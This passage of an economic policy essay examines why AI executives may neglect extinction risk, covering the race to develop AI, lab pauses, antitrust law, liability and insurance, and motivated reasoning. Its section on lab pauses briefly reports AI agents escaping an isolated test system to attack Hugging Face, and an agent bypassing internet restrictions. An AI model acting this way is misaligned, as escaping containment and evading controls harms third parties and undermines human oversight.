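This conclusion partly follows from the model's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how much the companies would have to want to win to produce such a race, but nobody has measured whether they want to win that much.

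There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Appetite for risk alone didn't explain their choices. The participants didn't face death if they lost, though, so they resemble companies risking money more than people risking extinction.

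### Promises and requests in 2026

Anthropic provided the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment. In its earlier safety policy, it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A revision that took effect in February 2026 dropped this promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). A company in the two-company game would behave the same way, taking care only when doing so wouldn't make it lose the prize.

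In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead described this as a market leader publicly offering to halt its most lucrative products on that condition.

The next month, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei signed, as did several chief scientists and co-founders. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

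On September 12 Amodei made the request in his own name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
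3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic thus committed unilaterally to letting people check its work, but it made slowing down depend on its competitors. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) read this as an admission that safety conflicts with commercial and geopolitical competition.

All of this fits the race account, in which every company prefers joint restraint and none wants to go first. It also fits a less flattering explanation, because a company gives up nothing by offering to slow down if everyone else does when the others probably won't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

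A slowdown that preserves each company's position benefits the leader most. Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100. If they slow down, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the follower has a 30% chance. If they race, they are equally likely to win, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves neither with the prize. The leader then expects 70 from slowing down and 45 from racing, while the follower expects 30 and 45. The follower should refuse to slow down unless it counts a disaster as a loss of more than 150 on top of losing the prize.

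Some leaders of trailing companies agreed anyway. Musk, whose company trailed both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. Their support counts against the idea that the leader's self-interest alone explains the proposal, although agreeing on social media commits a company to as little as proposing a slowdown does.

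Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. But he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). One would expect the head of a company that is behind its rivals to reject a slowdown. The delay is harder to explain by competition, because Meta held back alone.

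### Companies that paused

OpenAI also slowed down unilaterally. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped their isolated system, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other work, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The Indian Express put the training pause at a little more than two weeks and reported in mid-September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted that run on August 28.

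In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered all other training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

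Anthropic also had incidents that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

In the simplest version of the game, a company gains by going fast whatever its rivals do, so no company would pause. The pauses therefore show that competition can leave a developer some choice.

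They are compatible with a milder version. The July attack may have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk above the level at which racing is worthwhile. It also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and regulators, so the company had a selfish reason to prevent another. Two weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the one in the game, where being careful lowers a company's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. The open-ended pause is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI couldn't know how much of its lead it would give up.

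Amodei went somewhat further in December, in a second essay calling for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Unlike the September offer, this internal limit took effect without waiting for competitors. How much it slows Anthropic depends on how long the company would have taken between steps anyway.

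### "Our rivals would carry on"

Leaders who don't slow down usually say that somebody else would build the same thing. Anthropic said in June that a unilateral pause would change who was in front without creating the missing public deliberation, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead agreed that a unilateral pause would accomplish little, and recalled the 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

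Gan's model partly supports the reply. When one developer adopts the slower pace, risk across the industry falls by less than it would under a common rule. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that rivals would carry on exactly as before, because in the model they also slow down part of the way. Their response depends on how the prize works, so one company's restraint might lead rivals to show more restraint in one market and less in another.

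Every company can give the same reply. If OpenAI continues because Anthropic would, and Anthropic continues because OpenAI would, each describes its own position accurately, but neither explains why both are racing. The reply is a much better excuse for not pausing alone than for not offering to pause jointly, paying for verification or supporting a law that would bind rivals.

China makes the reply stronger because American law can't bind Chinese companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic itself, in a post describing two possible versions of 2028, argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that democracies keep their lead. A leader who believes a Chinese victory would be nearly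 as bad as a disaster has what Armstrong and colleagues call high enmity, and will accept more risk to prevent that victory.

How much a slowdown would help China depends on how long it lasts and how large the American lead is. *America First* suggests that the United States could perhaps slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research. If the lead is longer than that, American developers could take the time and still be ahead, but with a six-month lead they couldn't.

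Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and reporting rules because of China. It doesn't show that a year's pause would have little effect on the race, because a pause would slow development far more than testing would.

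### Antitrust law

American developers also say that the law makes it hard for them to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described concern inside these companies that cooperation could attract regulators' attention.

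Safety might not be an accepted defence if companies were accused of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to pause. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead adds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an illegal agreement existed. A company that lost in court could have to pay three times the damages.

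Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warned that the proposal would help established companies and hurt newcomers. Their suspicion is reasonable because an agreement to slow everyone's products could protect companies' profits as well as people's lives.

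Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement between companies, but it doesn't stop a company from pausing alone, testing a model for longer or admitting evaluators. Nor would it stop companies from obeying a statute that required them all to pause, since complying with a law isn't a conspiracy.

The government could also have included a limit on pace in its own agreement. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

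### The pressure to adopt AI

User companies also compete, but with much less at stake for humanity. Suppose two retailers share a market worth 100, and using AI raises a retailer's expected share from 50 to 60. If the retailer's AI purchases added one chance in a billion to the risk of extinction, buying AI would be worthwhile unless it counted extinction as a loss of at least 10 billion, a hundred million times the value of the market. For a frontier developer in the earlier game, the threshold was about seven times the prize.

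The retailers would also gain little from a pact. If both adopt AI, they may end up back at 50 each with a large software bill, and wish neither had started. But their customers would probably get lower prices, and the danger from frontier models would stay almost the same.

Delay also affects the two groups differently. A frontier developer that falls a year behind may never catch up if a rival is already using AI to speed up its own research. A retailer that waits a year can buy a better model, often at a lower price, and copy whatever worked for its competitors.

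The retailer's chief executive may still feel rushed, because her directors and investors judge her and can see whether she has announced an AI programme long before they can tell whether it is any good. If Stein's reasoning about profits also applies to AI adoption, she has an incentive to adopt early and visibly, even when waiting would be wiser. This may partly explain why most executives in Yale's poll thought their businesses were investing too little in AI, though they may simply have seen a good opportunity.

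At most, competitive pressure to adopt AI keeps human extinction off the agenda of a chief executive whose company uses the technology, since a board that wants to know why a rival adopted AI first is unlikely to discuss extinction. This pressure gives her no reason to say that AI could *never* destroy humanity.

Some companies that use AI do face something closer to the developers' game. Two banks might each cut testing short to be the first to let AI agents move customers' money. If a failure at one could spread to the other and the rest of the financial system, each bank's haste would add to a catastrophic risk, though not to the risk of extinction. Both might then be better off if they agreed to test for another six months.

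## Losses that fall on others

If a bank rushes an AI agent into service and the agent fails, the bank pays for part of the damage, and other banks and their customers pay for the rest. Economists call the rest an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would be an externality. *Limited liability*, the rule in company law that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, adds to the externality. When a company owes more than it owns, it goes bankrupt and the people it harmed don't receive all they are owed.

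An executive can therefore see the danger clearly and plan decades ahead, yet leave most of the harm out of her company's calculations because the company won't bear it. This could explain her decisions, but it gives her no reason to believe that AI could never destroy humanity.

### A bill larger than the company

A person or company is *judgment-proof* if they can't pay everything a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, since that is all they can lose.

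In Shavell's model, x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the harm. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x) × L. A company whose assets, A, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × A, so any harm beyond A has no effect on how much it spends on care.

For example, if a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss to society is $100 billion. Shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion. The other $90 billion falls on everyone else.

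An $8 billion safety measure that halves the risk would save society $50 billion in expected harm but shareholders only $5 billion, so a company that looks after its shareholders will turn it down. The company will also launch products that it shouldn't. If the risky model promises $30 billion in profit, shareholders gain $20 billion after their $10 billion expected loss, while society loses $70 billion minus whatever customers gain.

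These sums apply under *strict liability*, where a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays nothing if it took proper care. If a court would accept the $8 billion measure as proper care, the company buys it, because doing so removes the whole $10 billion of expected liability. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence for this reason. But courts would have to decide what proper care means for a technology that changes every few months.

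Shareholders may also lose more than their shares in the developer. A $10 trillion disaster would damage the other holdings of a pension fund that owns a slice of every large company, so the fund should want more safety than would make financial sense for the developer alone. A founder with nearly all his wealth in the developer has less reason to want that extra safety.

Whether real developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a $20 billion bill, which he took to be about the most commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Several start-ups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI. Developers have grown a great deal since. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in his figures. It was preparing to sell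 shares at a valuation near $2 trillion in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

A $10 trillion damages bill would bankrupt any AI developer. Victims would also collect much less than the developer's market value, because much of that value lies in expected profits and in staff who can leave.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness (being unable to pay for all the harm they might cause) does. He doubted that Altman or Musk would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is plausible for disasters of that size, but it applies less clearly to one that causes damage worth ten times the company's value.

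Companies that use AI impose a far smaller externality. A retailer whose AI purchases add a one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 trillion disaster imposes an expected cost of $10,000 on the world. Even if the law made the retailer pay all of it, its chief executive would hardly notice.

### Nobody left to sue

As the harm grows, the company's expected loss stays at $10 billion, so it bears a shrinking share of the total. After a $10 trillion disaster, a court could still hand the company's assets to the victims. After extinction, the extreme case, there would be no claimants, courts, insurers or creditors. The threat of damages therefore gives a developer no more reason to avoid extinction than to avoid a disaster that kills a million people. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that governments couldn't cover the loss either, because they too are judgment-proof against extinction.

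Share prices are also a poor guide to extinction risk. According to Common Dreams, which relayed a Reuters report, Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is compatible with a valuation near $2 trillion because extinction would make Coca-Cola shares, government bonds and houses worthless too. A 1% chance of extinction lowers the expected payoff of every investment by 1%, so it gives an investor no reason to sell Anthropic's shares and buy something else.

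Unlike extinction, a catastrophe that humanity survives could ruin the developer but leave a company like Coca-Cola in business. Investors who expected such a catastrophe would pay less for the developer's shares, but the lower price would reflect only the part of the loss that shareholders bear.

### What interest rates could reveal

An investor who fears extinction can spend money now instead of holding assets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that markets should therefore react to the danger. If people expected to die soon, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract lenders.

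For example, someone who would normally lend $100 in return for $102 next year would want about $103 (102/0.99) if she learned there was a 1% chance that nobody would be alive to collect. A 1% yearly risk of extinction therefore adds roughly one percentage point to the interest rate.

Optimism about AI would also raise interest rates, because people who expect it to make them much richer have less reason to save for the future and more reason to borrow against it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason. In his model, income from work passes to whoever controls AI systems, and a household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when they arrive. Competition for that share raises rates well before the technology exists.

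Yet when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Hopes and fears about AI both raise rates, so they can't have cancelled each other out. Either investors thought that transformative AI was a long way off, or markets were badly wrong about it. If investors were right that it was a long way off, an executive who was calm about the next ten years was right too.

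Low interest rates are much better evidence against a large risk than against a small one. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over 75 years is assuming a hazard rate of about 0.14% a year. Even if every investor agreed with her, interest rates would rise by only about 0.14 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

Even people who are quite frightened of extinction may keep saving for retirement. A couple who see a 10% chance of extinction before they retire still see a 90% chance of needing a pension. A trader who thinks interest rates are too low can bet on a rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened or hopeful while there is still time to collect. Market prices may therefore be slow to reflect a danger that only a few people see.

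### Executives would die too

Limited liability protects an executive's money, but it wouldn't save her or her children from extinction. This is a serious objection to the claim that executives neglect extinction risk because the losses fall on others.

The objection gets stronger when the executive is rich, because extra money is worth less to her. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models how much extinction risk is worth taking for economic growth. In his simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's spending by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (He made up the 1% for illustration.) It is worth continuing as long as

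chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in spending

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person spends in a year. For the average American, who spends about $40,000 and values a year of life at about $250,000, the multiple is about 6. The left side is then 6%, which is less than 10%, so using AI is worth the risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would be 12% and it would be best to stop at once.

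As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to further growth. At a 1% risk, they should stop when the multiple reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal:

- If γ = 1 (*log utility*), every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, and the multiple rises slowly. People should use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way.
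- If γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of spending can break through. The multiple reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer, and the total risk is about 4%.
- If γ = 3, the total risk worth taking is about 2%.

Jones notes that rich people should be less willing to gamble. His formulas show how much less willing they should be, given the same growth and yearly risk.

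| Spending per year | Total risk worth taking, γ = 1 | Total risk worth taking, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 33% | 4% |
| $400,000 | 16% | None |
| $4 million | None | None |

With log utility, anyone who spends more than about $2.2 million a year should refuse to use this AI for even one year. With γ = 2, the limit is about $63,000. A selfish chief executive should therefore be more cautious than almost all of her customers, at least if she stands to gain only more spending.

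An executive may also stand to gain a longer life, which doesn't lose its appeal as she gets richer. In a second version of the model, people face the whole extinction risk at once. Without any medical benefit, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth if γ = 2, and up to 1.9% if γ = 3. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. For an extremely rich person, growth hardly matters and the limit is about 25%, the risk at which the longer life stops being worth it. An ageing billionaire who expects AI to cure cancer could therefore accept a high risk of extinction for selfish reasons.

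The billionaire might still choose to wait if the delay were used to make AI safer, a possibility Jones leaves out. At a death rate of 1% a year, waiting a year gives the billionaire about a 1% chance of dying before the cures arrive, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

The model also leaves out power, fame and a place in history, which could matter to someone who has all the money she can use. If she expects a rival to build the same system anyway, her own decision may add much less risk than the model's 1%. And if she thinks AI is safe, fear of death gives her no reason to hold back.

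### One life and eight billion

An executive would bear only a tiny share of the losses from human extinction. She might be willing to give up $1 billion to save herself and her family from certain death. By that standard, a safety measure that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million to her. At only $1 million per life, the same measure is worth $8 trillion to the world's eight billion people. If she has to pay for the measure herself, the danger to her own life gives her reason to spend up to $1 million, far less than the measure is worth to the world.

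In Jones's model, by contrast, population size doesn't affect the choice of risk. A selfish person and a planner who cares about everyone would choose the same risk, because everyone shares equally in the growth and the danger. Their choices differ if one person gets more of the gain or bears more of the loss than others, and the head of a frontier developer may do both.

Giving more weight to future generations can widen the gap. In Jones's most extreme case, AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With γ = 2 and no medical benefit, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1% in exchange, or 3.1% if people in the distant future get more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight instead raises the limit to over 90%, because so many future people would live longer. That result is hard to accept, and Jones himself points out that many people consider a chance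 of human extinction worse than the same chance of death spread over individuals.

### Attempts to bring the cost back

Some American laws now put pressure on developers before anything goes wrong, but the penalties are small. California's frontier AI act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company worth $1 trillion, the maximum penalty for one violation is a millionth of its value. Private citizens can't sue a developer for breaking the act's safety rules.

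Other states have followed, as Tam describes in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Federal bills that would require audits or a way to shut systems down had not become law by November 2026. The White House accord on audits and safety controls is voluntary.

Congress has also argued about who should pay. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported that a House Democrat published a draft bill on October 7 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, opponents of a proposed liability shield, including some in the industry, say the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage risk properly.

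No one could sue after human extinction, so some legal scholars want developers to pay for near misses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* describes a proposal by Weil to add punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. If an accident did $10 million of damage and a jury found a one in 1,000 chance that it could have become a $10 trillion disaster, the developer might owe another $10 billion. However, juries would have to guess the probability, and the first serious accident might be the extinction event itself. The paper instead proposes that governments act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk.

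Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed copying the rules for nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents and some near misses, up to a fixed limit and whether or not they had been careless, and they would have to carry insurance for it. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

Available insurance doesn't yet come close to covering the largest AI developers' potential liabilities. In October 2026 the reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers thought those liabilities ran to tens or even hundreds of billions, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Some insurers are also adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies, which affects companies that use AI. An Aon executive said in *The coverage gap* that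 insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but they fear a fault in a popular model that sets off thousands of claims at once.

Even $20 billion of insurance would shift very little of the cost back to the developer. At a 1% yearly risk, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year, against an expected yearly harm to society of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could have paid the first $20 billion itself, so the policy wouldn't put any more money at stake. Its main benefit would be to give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer's work.

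Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead let a court halt a dangerous model before it causes harm. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to act if a model threatened to soon cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. This could work against extinction because it doesn't require anyone to collect money afterwards, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time.

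Personal penalties could reach an executive whose company is judgment-proof. Shavell thought that people with too little money to lose might still fear prison. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested a milder threat. If staff reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer could sometimes refuse to pay under the policy that protects directors from personal lawsuits, which would put the executive's own fortune at risk. That fortune, too, is tiny compared with $10 trillion. Punishing the person who made the mistake isn't always best, either. In a model by Pommey (2026), who pays matters when the people responsible can't afford the penalty, and in some cases the person who hired them should pay the whole fine.

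### What happened in other dangerous industries

The clearest evidence that such measures work comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas began to require drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) shows that large drillers broke water-protection rules about as often as before, while the small companies with the worst records left the business. Shavell's theory predicts this, since the small drillers were the ones who couldn't have paid for the damage.

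Such rules are easy to weaken. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that in 11 of 13 states, the deposits drillers must post are too small to cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. Companies can also pass the liability on. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that owners often sold wells that earned little to companies with lower revenue, and that wells were less likely to be sealed after a sale. Some sales may simply have moved wells to companies that could run them more cheaply. A frontier developer might try something similar by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay.

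Insurance can make an industry more dangerous. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than when its own $200 million was at stake. An insurer can look up a driller's record of spills, but an insurer of frontier AI has few past accidents to go on and would need access to a developer's own tests to know whether the developer was being careful.

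The Texas rule also worked because the damage from a bad well was small enough for an insurer to cover. No frontier developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, just as a small driller could not pay for a bad well, and no insurer could cover it either.

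## How incentives can change what an executive believes

Impatient investors, fast rivals and limited liability could shape what a chief executive does even if she knows exactly how dangerous AI is. But most of the executives in Yale's poll said they believed AI could never destroy humanity, and these pressures explain that answer only if they also make executives think the danger is less likely.

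Incentives might lead an executive to believe what suits her or to round a small probability down to zero. They might also influence the people below her, who decide how much bad news to pass on.

### When denial spreads

*Motivated reasoning* means reaching a belief partly because it is pleasant or useful to hold. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes several experiments in which people did this. In two of them, people learned how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their opinion of themselves fairly accurately after good news and too little after bad news, but showed no such bias when the experimenters assigned ranks at random. In another, Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at some future price and paid them for forecasting it accurately. Their forecasts still depended on whether they would profit from a high or low price.

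Bénabou models when colleagues can correct an executive's mistaken beliefs and when they make them worse. In his model, everyone working on a shared project hears the same news about it and can either accept it or put it out of mind. Denial feels better for a while, because people enjoy looking forward to success, but it leads them to carry on when they should stop.

Suppose five managers run a project that they think has a 90% chance of being sound. Each manager who presses ahead spends effort worth 1. If the project is sound, her effort adds 2 to everyone's payoff, including her own, and if it is unsound, it takes 2 from everyone. Hope and dread count for a fifth as much as the payoffs themselves. A warning then arrives that the project is unsound. One manager's choice looks like this:

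| | She accepts the warning | She ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **The other four accept it** | 0 | −1 |
| **The other four ignore it** | −9.6 | −9.4 |

If the others accept the warning, they stop, and she can stop too and lose nothing. Ignoring it would cost her 3 in effort and damage, while looking forward to a payoff of 10 is worth only 2. (She would expect the full 10 because someone who normally accepts warnings takes the lack of one as proof that all is well.)

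If the others ignore the warning, she will lose 8 because of them, whatever she does. If she accepts it, dread adds another 1.6, for a total of 9.6. If she ignores it, her real loss rises to 11, but she can go on thinking that the project is 90% likely to be sound and look forward to a payoff of 8. That anticipation is worth 1.6 to her and brings the total down to 9.4, so denial is now slightly better.

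When one person's denial leads them to do something that harms another, denial becomes more attractive to the person harmed. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". The effect reverses when a colleague's optimism is helpful even in bad times, because the bad news is then less painful to accept.

A group can settle into either realism or denial, for some strength of hope and dread, if

(1 − q) × (θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α) × (−θ_L)

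Here q is the chance that the project is sound. When everyone presses ahead, the project is worth θ_H to each person if it is sound and θ_L if it is unsound. The share of each person's payoff that depends on other people is 1 − α. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

A worse danger can lead people to stop denying it. If each manager who pressed ahead on an unsound project reduced everyone's payoff by 4 instead of 2, a manager would end up with −19.6 if she ignored the warning and −19.2 if she accepted it, so the shared denial would collapse. But when people's outcomes depend more on one another, or they start out more confident, worse news can instead drive a realistic group into denial. The model therefore doesn't settle whether the prospect of extinction would make a company acknowledge the danger or deny it.

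The model fits an AI race well. A leader who expects her rivals to race whatever she does faces a danger that comes mostly from other people, so acknowledging it brings her a lot of dread and little extra safety. The head of a company that uses AI rather than building it has even less to lose from a false belief, because being right would hardly help him make the world safer. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming. Motivated reasoning may therefore be most common among executives with the least influence over AI, although they also have less to gain from it than the head of OpenAI does.

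When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated reasoning at the level of a whole company or market. The closest evidence he cites comes from the American housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak, and were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed in the boom and weren't just profiting from other people's belief. But people optimistic about housing may also be more likely to take jobs in mortgages, so the jobs may not have caused their optimism.

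### Rounding down to zero

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared rational choice theory with studies of how managers think about risk. In the theory, managers multiply each outcome by its probability, but March and Shapira found that managers paid little attention to probability estimates and more to how much they could lose and whether they would hit their targets. *Risk Taking*, Shapira's later survey of 700 managers, found that they imagined scenarios rather than estimating probabilities.

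A manager can't think about every possible disaster, so she needs some probability below which she ignores a risk, whatever its size. If she puts the chance of extinction below that cut-off, she will leave it out of her decisions, even though no loss is larger.

Suppose a company plans only for events with at least a 1% chance of happening in a given year. An executive who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% over 75 years is assuming about 0.14% a year, so the company wouldn't plan for it. If the company is an AI developer worth $1 trillion, it would be ignoring an expected loss of $1.4 billion a year, counting only its own value. It could also overlook a risk above 1% by assessing each part separately. If AI could cause a catastrophe in ten separate ways, each with a 0.5% chance a year, all ten would fall below the cut-off, though their combined chance is almost 5%.

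So far, this only explains how executives leave a risk out of decisions. The omission could turn into a belief if nobody collects evidence about a risk that isn't on the list. If a pollster then asked an executive about that risk, she would remember years of meetings in which nobody serious brought it up, and she would answer "never". That last step is a guess, and neither March and Shapira's paper nor the later survey tested it.

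A cut-off would also make opinions change abruptly. If a small rise in an executive's estimate, from 0.9% to 1.1% a year, crossed the cut-off, she would go from ignoring the danger to ranking it near the top of her list, because she would now consider how large it is. This might help explain why Yale's respondents split between "never" and "within ten years", although the survey offered no answer in between.

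March and Shapira also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Managers in Shapira's survey felt a strong need to stay in control. At least one leader of a frontier developer thinks about AI similarly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that their choices matter, but a person who feels in control of a risk can easily underestimate it, and in a race, rivals hold much of the control.

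These studies are decades old and concern ordinary business decisions, where a manager has usually seen something similar go wrong. Insensitivity to probability could be worse for a danger that nobody has experienced, or it could matter less because extinction is strange enough to make people stop and think.

### The Challenger estimates

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

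The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

People also disagreed about the main engines:

| Who estimated | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
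| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rank can't fully explain the pattern, since the manufacturer's engineers gave a probability of failure 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did. Perhaps people who had more to lose if the engine was bad found it easier to believe it was reliable, though four informal estimates are too few to show this.

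Feynman made his own estimate from the record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, but only three failures came in the second half of that running time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for 500 seconds on a mission, so the estimate is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers hadn't yet solved.

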